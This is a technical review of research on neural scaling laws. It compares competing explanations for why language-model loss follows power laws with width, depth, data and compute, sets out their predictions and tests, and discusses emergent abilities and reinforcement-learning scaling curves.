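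In the linear models of the previous section, by contrast, the loss comes from features that the model has not learned at all. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, compares such a model to a basket that holds a limited number of bricks, and a language model to a bottle of compressed gas. If a network stores every feature imperfectly, the frequencies of the features affect how much the interference adds to the loss, which changes the coefficient of the scaling law.

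According to the review, the measured exponent supports this account of the model's output layer but does not establish what drives the loss of the whole network. The review recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

### Layers that average out their errors

Each layer of a Transformer adds an update to the hidden state. Extra layers could build more abstract features out of earlier ones. They could also divide a smooth path from input to output into smaller steps, much as a simulation of a planet's orbit becomes more accurate with shorter time steps. Or many layers could make similar rough corrections whose errors partly cancel.

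Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for signs of each in Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers turned the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each layer's update was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. If the extra layers were adding new levels of abstraction, the earlier layers' updates should have stayed the same size. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path.

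When ℓ layers work by averaging, each contributes about 1/ℓ of the total change, with an error also proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is only about √ℓ times one layer's error, which makes it proportional to 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path, the error of each step would be proportional to 1/ℓ², and the same calculation would give a loss that falls as 1/ℓ³.

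The team checked both predictions by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. When the deep network's layers were random and independent, the depth exponent was about 1. When its layers were all identical, which creates a smooth path, the exponent started near 1 and rose to about 3 with long training. But if the outputs were also sharply peaked, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1.

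Since text is also peaked, unfinished learning of a smooth path could produce an exponent of 1 in a language model too. The unrelated updates are thus better evidence for averaging than the exponent is, though the team acknowledges that another mechanism might produce the same signs. Layers can still specialize to some extent under averaging. In the largest Pythia model, one group of layers retrieves facts about the Space Needle and a later group uses them to output "Seattle", and the averaging could happen within each group.

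### The one-third and one-sixth laws

Liu and Gore add the three penalties to the irreducible loss E:

L = E + P/m + Q/ℓ + B/D^(1/3)

P, Q and B are coefficients. The number of training tokens D replaces training time because each step of ordinary pretraining uses new text. The sum omits interactions between the penalties, which Liu and Gore expect to be small in large, well-trained models.

The formula implies a best shape for a network. A Transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, not counting embeddings, because each layer has roughly 4m² weights in its attention part and 8m² in the rest. For a fixed N, the depth is N/(12m²), so the penalty for limited size is

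P/m + 12Qm²/N

This is smallest when its slope with respect to m is zero, which means P/m² = 24Qm/N. Substituting N = 12m²ℓ gives

m/ℓ = P/(2Q)

The best ratio of width to depth is the same at every size, so both should grow as N^(1/3). Both penalties then fall as N^(−1/3), and their sum is A/N^(1/3), with A = 3^(4/3) P^(2/3) Q^(1/3). Many developers already keep the ratio fixed, although *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) noted that existing theory could not show this to be the best use of compute.

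For the Chinchilla runs, P is 381 and Q is 2.98, so the best network is about 64 times as wide as it is deep. Halving or doubling that ratio raises the size penalty by only 5 or 6%, which fits Kaplan's early finding that shape matters little.

The compute law follows from the same formula. Compute is C = 6ND, and the penalties for size and data are A/N^(1/3) and B/D^(1/3). Their product, AB/(ND)^(1/3), depends only on compute. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so for a given amount of compute the loss is lowest when the two penalties are equal. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)³, and N and D both grow as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla rule. Each penalty and the reducible loss fall as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss takes 64 times the compute, compared with 49 times on the corrected Chinchilla values.

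### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia, the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and Farseer. Farseer is a large set of runs that Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made to develop a more flexible scaling law in *Predictable Scale*. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. As a check, they repeated the fits with free exponents.

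| Models | Left out of the fit | Exponents when left free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: 8 models, 13 checkpoints each | First one or two checkpoints; the two smallest models for width and depth | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 in four models |
| Chinchilla: 245 runs | The 10 with the least data | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer: 404 runs | The 80 with the highest loss | Parameters 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

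These values are fairly close to the predictions of 1/3 for time, data and parameters, and 1 for width and depth. For Chinchilla, the version of the formula with one term for size and one for data predicts a loss of 1.95, which is between the 1.94 and 1.97 from the two published fits.

The evidence is stronger for some exponents than for others. The Pythia runs test the time exponent well, but their width and depth terms rest on only six models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and Liu and Gore consider that part less conclusive. The Farseer runs can't separate width from depth, because the developers kept the ratio between them constant. Only the Chinchilla runs test the two separately over a wide range, and their depth exponent is uncertain by 0.20.

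The Chinchilla data exponent also depends on how researchers fit it. Liu and Gore count both published values, 0.28 and 0.37, as support for 1/3, but only 0.37, the corrected value, should count. Its margin of error makes it compatible with 1/3. The choice of runs moved the exponent by four times its stated error, from 0.30 ± 0.01 in the depth study by Liu and colleagues, which used about 200 of the same runs, to 0.34 ± 0.01 in the later fit to 235 runs.

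Liu and Gore have a theoretical reason to drop poorly trained models, since the formula describes only the later part of training. But the theory does not specify where that part begins. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents, then chose the cutoff that gave the smallest errors in the fitted values. This can favour dropping runs that do not fit those exponents.

A good fit with fixed exponents does not rule out other exponents either. If a model grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 1/3 reduces the size penalty to 22% of its earlier value, and an exponent of 0.30 reduces it to 25%. The penalty is a small part of the total loss, so both curves can look accurate, even though 0.30 differs from 1/3 by about three times the stated error.

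### Results that do not fit

Li and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the Farseer runs. They found that an equation with constant exponents was systematically wrong for very small and very large amounts of data, so they let the data exponent vary with model size. Their fitted formula gives an exponent of about 0.42 at 200 million parameters, 0.31 at one billion and 0.21 at 6.4 billion. On these values, the exponent falls past 1/3 as models grow and does not settle there. They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, whereas universality requires it to stay constant.

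The flexible formula predicted the losses of runs outside the fitted range with an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for a Chinchilla equation. These runs included a model with 25.1 billion parameters, several times larger than any in the fit. However, the formula has nine adjustable numbers and implies that a large enough model would have zero loss, which is impossible for unpredictable text. It may therefore describe the measured range well without showing how the exponents behave in the limit. A fairer comparison would fit Liu and Gore's formula to the smaller models and use it to predict the loss of the largest.

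Computer code is a more direct test of whether data affect only the coefficients. It is easier to predict than ordinary text, so its distributions should be peaked enough for the theory to apply. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code and fitted a data exponent of 0.298, which is near 1/3, and a parameter exponent of 0.485, which is far above it. At a larger budget of 5.36 × 10^21 operations, 150 tokens per parameter worked better than 20 or 424. A high ratio alone would not contradict universal exponents, because the ratio depends on the coefficients, but the fits imply that the best ratio also rises with compute. These results are a serious difficulty for the theory but do not refute it, because the models covered only a 19-fold range of sizes and a fitted exponent can shift with the estimate of the irreducible loss.

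The evidence on shape is weaker. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 Transformers and concluded that the best width grows as compute to the power 0.34 and the best depth as compute to the power 0.12, whereas universality predicts 1/6 for both. They also found that a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model of similar size, while the formula with Chinchilla's coefficients predicts almost no difference. But their exponents imply that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.80, far from the 0.5 that the Chinchilla and Farseer runs support. Unsuitable training settings could also have raised the deeper model's loss.

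Gundlach's team measured compute exponents well below 1/6 for both LSTMs and Transformers, which is another problem. Those networks were very small, though, and may not have reached the later part of training. Other researchers predict lower data exponents from the statistics of text, and Liu and Gore similarly think those exponents apply early in training.

### What would refute universality

Explanations like these can explain away any result that contradicts the hypothesis unless the theory specifies in advance which networks it covers. Liu and Gore expect other universality classes, meaning groups of networks with different fixed exponents, but they do not yet know what separates one class from another. The early evidence they cite for another class is a toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), in which superposition gives a training-time exponent near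 1.

The mechanisms can still be tested. Researchers could train the same design on data sets with different feature frequencies but equally peaked distributions. If the exponents kept changing late in training, with well-chosen settings, the central claim would be wrong. If softmax causes the one-third law, making the correct distributions flat should remove it. Researchers could also reduce the overlap between features without changing the width. If the loss stayed the same, interference could not explain the width law.

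Some evidence already supports part of this view. Barkeshli's team found power laws in models trained on random graphs, even though the data contained no power law (see the section on experiments). This weakens the claim that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data, but it does not show that the exponents are the same for all data.

### Steps or new data

In the softmax account, the data penalty falls because the model takes more training steps, and the amount of text matters only because each step normally uses new text. Liu and Gore therefore argue that pretraining may be limited by steps. Once a data set is large and varied enough to give accurate gradients, a developer could keep lowering the loss by reusing it. The usual scaling formula, by contrast, suggests that developers will eventually run out of text.

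This matters most where good data are scarce. Luo and colleagues think a shortage of high-quality code is one reason specialized coding models have stayed small. If developers could reuse code without much loss, they could train larger models on what they already have. The extra training steps would still require compute, which would then become the limit.

The fits cannot test this claim, because steps and new text increase together in nearly all of these runs. The derivation also assumes gradients averaged over all possible text. On a repeated data set, training follows the gradient for that set alone, and the random-label experiments showed that networks can memorize their training examples. At some point, more steps would lower the loss on the training text but not on new text. A direct test would compare runs with the same number of steps and learning rates, some on new text and some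 on repeated text, and measure how many repetitions it takes before their losses diverge.

The claim also affects how developers choose the batch size. For a fixed amount of text, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. If the learning rate stays the same, the one-third law implies a data penalty about 26% higher. Larger batches usually permit a higher learning rate, which offsets part of that increase. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's large, constant batch may partly explain why its data coefficient is about twice Chinchilla's. If they are right, developers could train better models on the same text by changing the batch size and learning rate, though the exponent would stay at 1/3.

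## Experiments that test the explanations

If the structure of text sets the data exponent, researchers should be able to calculate the exponent from measurements of that structure, without fitting a curve to a series of training runs. And if a power law in the loss always comes from a power law in the data, the loss of networks trained on data without one should not follow a power law. Two teams tested these predictions in 2026. The calculation succeeded on two small collections of text, but the loss of networks trained on data without power laws still followed a power law.

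### Calculating an exponent from text

A model needs more data to learn from distant context than from nearby words. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the data exponent based on this observation.

Words such as "doctor" and "patient" appear n tokens apart more often than they would by chance, and the excess shrinks as n grows. The team calculated this excess for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, then took the largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern. They assumed that this value falls as n^−b, where b is a correlation exponent unrelated to the b in the Chinchilla equation.

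A training set is only a sample of the language. A frequency estimated from D tokens has a random error proportional to 1/√D, and a correlation stands out only if it is larger than that error. Leaving out constants, the condition is

n^−b > 1/√D

which is the same as n < D^(1/(2b)). This limit is the prediction horizon, the greatest distance at which D tokens reveal anything useful.

More context also makes the next token less uncertain. The lowest possible loss for a model that sees only the previous n tokens falls towards the irreducible loss, and the team assumed that the gap shrinks as n^−g. A model that makes good use of everything within its horizon and nothing beyond it then has

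reducible loss ∝ (horizon)^−g = D^(−g/(2b))

For one of the collections studied, b is 0.88 and g is 0.325. Doubling the horizon therefore takes 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much data and lowers the reducible loss by about 20%. The data exponent is g/(2b) = 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185.

The formula has no constants to adjust, but it assumes a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its horizon. If the model learned more slowly than the horizon grew, the speed of learning would set the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks and kernel regression, which perform poorly when there are very many possible long contexts. They tested the assumption in one of their Transformers by examining predictions from up to 12 earlier tokens, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the horizon argument requires. For every number of earlier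 tokens, the loss approached its floor with an exponent above 0.185, as the assumption requires.

### Stories and encyclopedia articles

The team tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained b by counting pairs of tokens. They could not obtain g by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length and most long contexts never recur, so they used trained models instead. A model's loss after n tokens of context cannot be lower than the true uncertainty, and the loss gets closer to that limit as the training set grows.

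So g comes from a well-trained model as well as from the text. But g describes how one model's loss varies with context, while the prediction concerns models trained on different amounts of data, so the test is not circular. On TinyStories, Mamba (a non-Transformer network) and a system that only counts matching passages gave similar curves.

For each amount of data, the team tuned the training settings and checked that a larger model would not do better. The basic GPT-2-style model had about 98 million parameters, and the largest of that style had 600 million.

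| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Uncertainty exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted slope g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed slope, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed slope, all fitted training sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The observed slopes agree with the predictions within the errors. On TinyStories, the slopes became shallower as the team included more data. The team expected this to happen once the horizon approached the models' maximum context length.

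They also tested the theory on the shape of the learning curves. Predictions made from 2, 10 or 50 earlier tokens each have their own curve of loss against data. According to the theory, multiplying each loss by n^g and dividing each amount of data by n^(2b) should make all the curves coincide. This is a stricter test than the slope, which depends only on the ratio of g to b. The curves coincided for the GPT-2-style models on both collections, and the match got visibly worse when the team moved b outside its measured range. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, however, the curves matched best with b between 0.6 and 0.7. With b at 0.65, the formula gives a slope of 0.25, but the model's measured slope was compatible with 0.185. The team did not explain the discrepancy.

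The WikiText values rest on few data points. The estimate of g uses three, and the estimate of b uses six, at distances of up to 32 tokens, because correlations fall at a different rate beyond that. On both collections the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, enough for grammar and a few sentences, while current models can read more than 100,000. If b stayed at 0.88, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times the data. The change in rate after 32 tokens in WikiText is a reason to doubt that b would stay constant that far.

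Other work supports the general premise. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found power laws in how much long texts reveal about what comes next, with the same form at every length it measured. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) found that a related theory mostly fit measurements from several language models very well, but uncertainty in the Qwen and Llama models at first fell faster than a power law. Pair correlations are also a crude measure of structure, because, as *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) points out, such long-range statistics can reflect a text's repeated vocabulary and topics even when the local word order is scrambled.

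### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on random walks over graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node is a token, so a model has to learn which nodes are neighbours.

In the main experiment, the graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 randomly placed edges, so each node had about 13 neighbours on average. The walk was equally likely to move to any of them. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. The data therefore lack the power laws that the spectral and quanta accounts depend on, and the tokens do not form an obvious manifold either.

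The loss still fell as a power law, with a parameter exponent of 1.03 and a data exponent of 0.75. (The paper calls these α_D and β_N, where the subscript gives the quantity held fixed.) The team compared each fit with an exponential curve that also levels off at a floor. The last two columns below show how many times larger the exponential's average squared error was than the power law's.

| Graph | Power laws in the data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Error ratio, parameters | Error ratio, data |
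|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | No | 0.67 | 0.68 | 8 | 58 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | No | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges, a few of the nodes highly connected | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5 | 38 |
| 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | No | 2.44 | 1.36 | 3 | 8 |

The power law fit better than the exponential in every comparison, though for most of these graphs by a smaller factor than the 50 to 100 that the paper gives as its overall range for data. An exponential is only one alternative, so this result does not prove that the curve is exactly a power law.

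A power law in the amount of data is not very surprising here, because learning the graph by counting how often each node follows each other node would also produce one. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the reducible loss from counting would be about 49,200/D for the main graph, or 0.05 after a million tokens and 0.005 after ten million. This is the variance-limited scaling described earlier, with an exponent of 1. This scaling does not explain why the Transformers' exponent was 0.75 on the main graph and 1.36 on the largest one.

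The power law in parameters is harder to explain. A network of width 128, the smallest the team lists, has about a million parameters in its token table alone, or 20 for every edge of the main graph. Small networks therefore probably had enough parameters to represent the solution, but training didn't find it in the available steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more good solutions that gradient descent can reach. They add that the power law might disappear if each size of network were trained with the best possible method for that size. The power law would then come from training, as the universality hypothesis proposes, but the data exponents on these graphs are at least twice the one-third that the hypothesis predicts for language models.

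The graphs give mixed evidence on whether data affect the exponents. Adding a power law to the main graph hardly changed the data exponent, but resizing the graph changed both exponents a lot. It seems that the loss's power law need not come from the data, but the exponents can still depend on what the network has to learn.

### From word pairs to real text

The same team then moved step by step from random walks to language. They generated their simplest text from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in a large set of web pages, which is equivalent to a walk on a graph with 50,000 nodes and 33 million weighted edges. For the intermediate steps, they trained Transformers with one or two layers on the web pages and sampled text from them. The estimated irreducible loss falls along the series because richer text contains more clues to the next token.

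| Training text | Irreducible loss | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages, same training setup | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web pages, standard parameterization | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that the parameter exponent falls steadily as text becomes more complex, while the data exponent stays near 0.5. The drop from token pairs to the one-layer text is far larger than the spread of the estimates. The later part of the trend depends on which row represents real language. In the first four rows, which use maximal update parameterization, the parameter exponent stops falling at 0.50 while the data exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.41. The lower parameter exponent of 0.35 comes from runs that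 used standard parameterization, longer contexts and larger batches.

On the same web pages, changing the training setup moved the parameter exponent by 0.15, three times as much as switching from one-layer to two-layer text. The team takes this as preliminary evidence that maximal update parameterization makes better use of parameters. If so, a developer could raise the exponent without changing the data. But these models had only two or four layers, and nobody has shown that the gain holds in larger ones.

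### Whether the exponents depend on the data

Cagnetta and colleagues appear to contradict the universality hypothesis. They predict exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 for two different texts, while the hypothesis requires 1/3 for both. Liu and Gore acknowledge the conflict and suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. In their account, the exponent depends on the data early on, when the model's predictions are fairly flat, and becomes 1/3 later, when the predictions are peaked.

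This cannot work if the text-based formula keeps holding as the amount of data grows. Training once through D tokens cannot give a lower loss than the best possible use of those tokens. But if the best achievable reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.185, a single-pass curve with an exponent of 1/3 would eventually drop below it. So either the formula stops applying at some point, or 0.185 is not the exponent of the reducible loss.

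The second possibility is likely. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the raw loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting the irreducible loss, and did the same when they measured g. Their test remains valid because the omission affects the predicted and observed slopes equally, so the two can agree whatever the irreducible loss is. But their slopes can't be compared with exponents such as Chinchilla's 0.37, which describe only the reducible loss.

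The size of the effect can be estimated from the corrected Chinchilla formula. With unlimited parameters, the raw loss it predicts has a slope of about 0.21 at 100 million tokens (roughly the size of WikiText) and about 0.14 at one billion, although the exponent of the reducible loss is 0.37 throughout. Most of the slopes Cagnetta's team measured fall within this range. The formula was fitted to different text and mostly to larger training sets, so the calculation shows only that the two sets of numbers may be compatible.

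The difference between the two collections is also uncertain. The predictions differ by 0.044, with a combined error of about 0.028. The observed slopes clearly differ for the smallest training sets but overlap when all the fitted training sets are included. Even if the raw slopes do differ, the reason could be that irreducible loss makes up a larger share of the total loss in one collection than in the other.

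Fitting choices matter just as much for large models. Liu and colleagues suspect that Kaplan's early data exponent of 0.095 was so low because that study assumed an irreducible loss of zero. Estimates from the Chinchilla runs range from 0.28 to 0.37, depending on the equation and the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model size and got values mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Their curves had one sixth of the squared error of a single equation for all sizes, but many more fitted parameters. Nearly all their fits shifted with the range of runs they included, and the usual error bars leave out this uncertainty.

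Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, altered data to see how scaling changed. Reversibly re-encoding text left the scaling curves almost unchanged. When they added increasing noise to hospital patients' measurements, which a model used to predict deaths, the fitted data exponent fell from 0.28 to 0.24 and then 0.19. This fall may not show that data set the exponent, because in the formula that Han and colleagues propose, lost information changes only the coefficient of the data term and the irreducible loss. The fitted irreducible loss nearly doubled over the same three noise levels, and a small error in it would shift the exponent. Lavie and colleagues add that exponents can depend on how researchers preprocess the data.

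Artificial languages would make the universality test suggested earlier more precise. Cagnetta and Wyart have worked with simple grammars in which researchers can set b and g independently. Researchers could build two languages with equally peaked next-token distributions, one with a predicted exponent of 0.2 and the other with 0.5, and train the same Transformer on both. The irreducible loss of an artificial language can be calculated exactly rather than fitted. If the reducible loss fell with exponents near 0.2 and 0.5, the structure of the data would determine the exponent. If both exponents settled near 1/3, universality would be right.

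Testing the language with the 0.5 exponent would require two kinds of training run, one that sees each token once and one that repeats the data until the loss stops improving. Liu and Gore's law concerns training steps, so it could limit the exponent to 1/3 in the first kind of run while the second reached 0.5. An easier first step would be to add an irreducible loss term and refit the learning curves of Cagnetta and colleagues, who have published their code.

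### Predicted and measured exponents

The table compares the main explanations with measurements. The measured values come from the corrected Chinchilla fit, except in the last two rows and where a row says otherwise.

| Account | Measured in advance | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Dimension above 90 in a small GPT-2 | Parameter exponent of at least about 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Spectral | Nothing | Equal parameter and data exponents | 0.35 and 0.37 |
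| Quanta | Parameter exponent of 0.35 | Data exponent of 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Percolation | Nothing | Data exponent of 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Universality | Nothing | Parameter and data exponents of 0.33 | 0.35 and 0.37; for code, 0.49 and 0.30 |
| Text statistics, TinyStories | b and g | Raw slope of 0.185 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Text statistics, WikiText | b and g | Raw slope of 0.141 | 0.13 to 0.17 |

Only the text-statistics formula uses measurements of a particular text collection to give a narrow range that contains the observed value, but it applies only to the raw loss and to scaling with data.

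### How far theory has come

Researchers can fit the loss well enough to plan training runs, but they don't agree on the equation. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss, which roughly halved the error on runs left out of the fit. That would help developers, but such a network has no exponents for theorists to explain.

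Theorists have several competing explanations for why the loss follows a power law. Unequal frequencies in the data, a limited prediction horizon, the softmax function and sampling error can each produce one. The random graphs show that a power law in the data is not always necessary, though one may still matter in language. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) notes that similar learning curves can come from too little data, too limited a representation or unfinished training. A good fit to the loss therefore cannot identify the cause, so researchers have to change each mechanism separately to test it.

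Cagnetta and colleagues can now predict the data exponent for small Transformers limited by data, but they must first train at least one good model to measure g. Nobody has done the same for a language model's parameter exponent. Rigorous results are more limited. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), they have only recently been extended to shallow networks that learn features, and none covers attention, the operation that gives Transformers access to earlier tokens. The review also notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, and that current theory only partly explains this.

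Even the successful formula may not be a firm limit. On simple artificial languages, Transformers trained to predict the last token follow it, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, do better than it predicts. Cagnetta and colleagues are unsure whether this result carries over to natural language, but they take it as a hint that some undiscovered combination of architecture and training method might achieve a larger exponent on text.

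## Why predicting loss is not predicting abilities

The theories discussed so far all concern the loss. Even if one of them is right, it doesn't explain why a lower loss brings new abilities, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem.

### What a power law leaves out

The solvable models described earlier place few requirements on their data. Maloney and colleagues' model works with random features, as long as the eigenvalues of the data's covariance (the table of how strongly each pair of quantities varies together) fall as a power law. Someone could therefore create meaningless data with such eigenvalues, train a large model on them and get a smooth scaling curve. The model would predict those data very well but could do nothing else. So language models cannot get their abilities from a power law in the loss.

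Data can follow an exact rule that its covariance doesn't show. For example, suppose the first two of three bits are coin flips, and the third is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of these bits are uncorrelated, so their covariance is the same as that of three separate coin flips. A model that used only covariance would have to guess the third bit, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a model that had learned the rule would predict it with zero loss. Programs and proofs contain many rules that involve several elements at once.

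Learning such a rule lowers the loss, but too little to notice in the average. If the rule applies to one token in 10,000, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00007. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling that model's training data lowers the loss by 0.017, roughly 250 times as much. A scaling law predicts the sum of many small improvements, but we can't use it to identify any of them.

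This argument does not establish that the power law for text comes from covariance. In the random-graph experiments, loss followed a power law even when the data contained none, and trained features scale better than random ones. The argument also does not make loss irrelevant to ability. To predict the next line of a proof, a model has to infer what follows from the earlier lines, so training on text that contains proofs rewards that ability. Theorists lack an account of which abilities appear at which loss. The quanta account, in which a model learns separate skills one by one, comes closest, but it does not identify the skills that make up programming.

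### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On the MMLU exam, models trained with about 10^22 operations scored at chance level, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 scored much higher. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

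A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how the tests were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the score is p^10. The table assumes that p rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

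| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Accuracy per step | Tasks with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first three models would each solve fewer than one on average, so they would seem to lack the ability. The last model would solve about 35, even though accuracy per step did not jump. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that Schaeffer's team saw the same pattern in real addition problems, where larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

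Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps. But multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, which weakens their objection. A model gets no credit for giving the right option more probability until that option becomes the most probable.

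Later results suggest that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that on certain tasks an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

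Smooth underlying progress only partly helps a forecaster, and only if someone has measured the accuracy per step and knows how many steps the real task has. Even then, a small error in the per-step forecast becomes a large error in the forecast for the whole task. If a forecaster expects 90% accuracy per step and the model reaches 95%, the score on a ten-step task will be about 60% instead of 35%. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, since a single wrong step makes a proof invalid.

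### Forecasting test scores from small models

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often loss predicts task scores. They looked for a smooth curve relating score to loss on each of 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had reported reliable scaling, and found one for 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

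The answer also depended on which text the team used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when the team measured loss on ordinary web text, but one collection seemed much better than the other when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better.

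The 39% depends partly on how the experiments were run, though. On another common-sense test, scores rose and fell in the 2024 study but improved smoothly in a 2025 study with a different setup that included more answer choices. On a third test, the trend disappeared in the newer study only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better measurement might therefore raise the share of predictable tasks. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and compare the situation to the early years of neural networks, before researchers learned to train them reliably.

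Loss is a better guide for comparing models than for forecasting what they can do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on earlier findings that models trained on the same text have about the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. They checked this on networks of 4 to 134 million parameters with two placements of the normalization layers. On several easy tests, including one of school science questions, all the networks followed a common trend between loss and score. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing which abilities that loss will bring. Comparing designs on small networks takes little compute, because one run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

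The rule fails when the training text changes, and better text has been a major source of progress. It also covers only pretraining. Later training and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities while its pretraining loss hardly changes, as happened between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A pass rate cannot rise above 100%, and it often levels off well below that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

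R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of M and 90% at three times M.

Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. In the longest run, the curve fitted to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000, with a fitted ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, which fell to 0.74 when the team left out results from before 5,000 GPU-hours. At very high compute, the S-curve approaches the power law A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The two differ earlier in a run, where most of the measurements are.

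The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as on the task. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches also raised it, while several popular techniques only changed how fast the model reached it. The next change to the recipe may move the ceiling again, so the formula can't show how far reinforcement learning could take a model. Khatri and colleagues describe the field's methods as "more art than science", and assembled their own recipe by testing existing techniques one at a time.

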